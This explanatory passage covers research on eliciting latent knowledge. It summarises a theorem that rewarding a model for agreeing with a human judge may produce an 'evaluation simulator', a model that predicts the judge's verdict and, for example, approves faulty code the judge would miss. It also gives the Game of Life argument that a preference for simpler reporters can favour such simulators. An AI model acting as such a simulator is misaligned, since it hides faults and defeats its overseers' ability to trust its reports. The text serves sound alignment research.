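Developers could instead train the model to be honest by rewarding good answers, without using its activations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this cannot be guaranteed to work.

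They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and rewards it for agreeing with her. She is right about all the code used in training, but she would miss some subtler faults. An honest model would get every reward in training, and so would a model that predicts her verdict. A model of this second kind is an evaluation simulator, which extends ARC's human simulator to any kind of judge. When the code contains a fault that the engineer would miss, the honest model reports it, but the simulator approves the code.

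The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish among models that perform perfectly in training, however they behave afterwards. Such a method may produce a simulator. More feedback of the same kind does not help, because both models already fit all of it. A companion theorem covers judges who make mistakes in training. If a model can learn to predict those mistakes, every model that performs perfectly is a simulator, because perfect performance requires reproducing them.

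The main theorem shows only that a simulator may result, and gives no probability. It also doesn't apply to a method that favours honest models for other reasons, such as one that examines their activations or prefers simpler or faster reporters. Christiano and colleagues explored several such preferences in 2021, and Christiano then gave about a 50 per cent chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

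A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and who explain what they see using a few kinds of moving object. A direct translator has to contain the full cell pattern for each kind of object, while a human simulator needs only the people's rules for how the objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the translator grows faster than the simulator and may end up more complicated.

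Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that favour the developer. They assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, so nobody has to translate points in space into "in the robber's bag" or viruses into miasma. They also assume that the model is never wrong about what it observes. Even then, the developer cannot guarantee honest answers. The theorem is not evidence that language models have beliefs, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the model has them and represent them as a causal model of the world.

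They say they use "knowledge" in its everyday sense, but their appendix defines when a fact is knowable, and the definition is close to Dretske's. A fact is knowable if, whatever the model observes, its observations leave only one possibility with a probability above zero. They prove that when a fact is knowable and the model is capable enough, the model's honest answers about it are exactly the true ones.

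Something can be knowable without being known. The paper's example is a football referee whose linesmen are always right about offside. He thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores their signals and gets a decision wrong. He saw the signals, and they carried the information, but that information did not cause him to believe what they showed.

Honesty does not require knowledge either. A model that answers "Finnish" from a surname alone, as in case B, is honest if that is its best guess, even if it assigns that answer a probability of only 40 per cent and every other language a lower one. If a developer solved the problem as Friedl and colleagues define it, her model would always report its best guess, but she would still need to find out which guesses depended on the facts.
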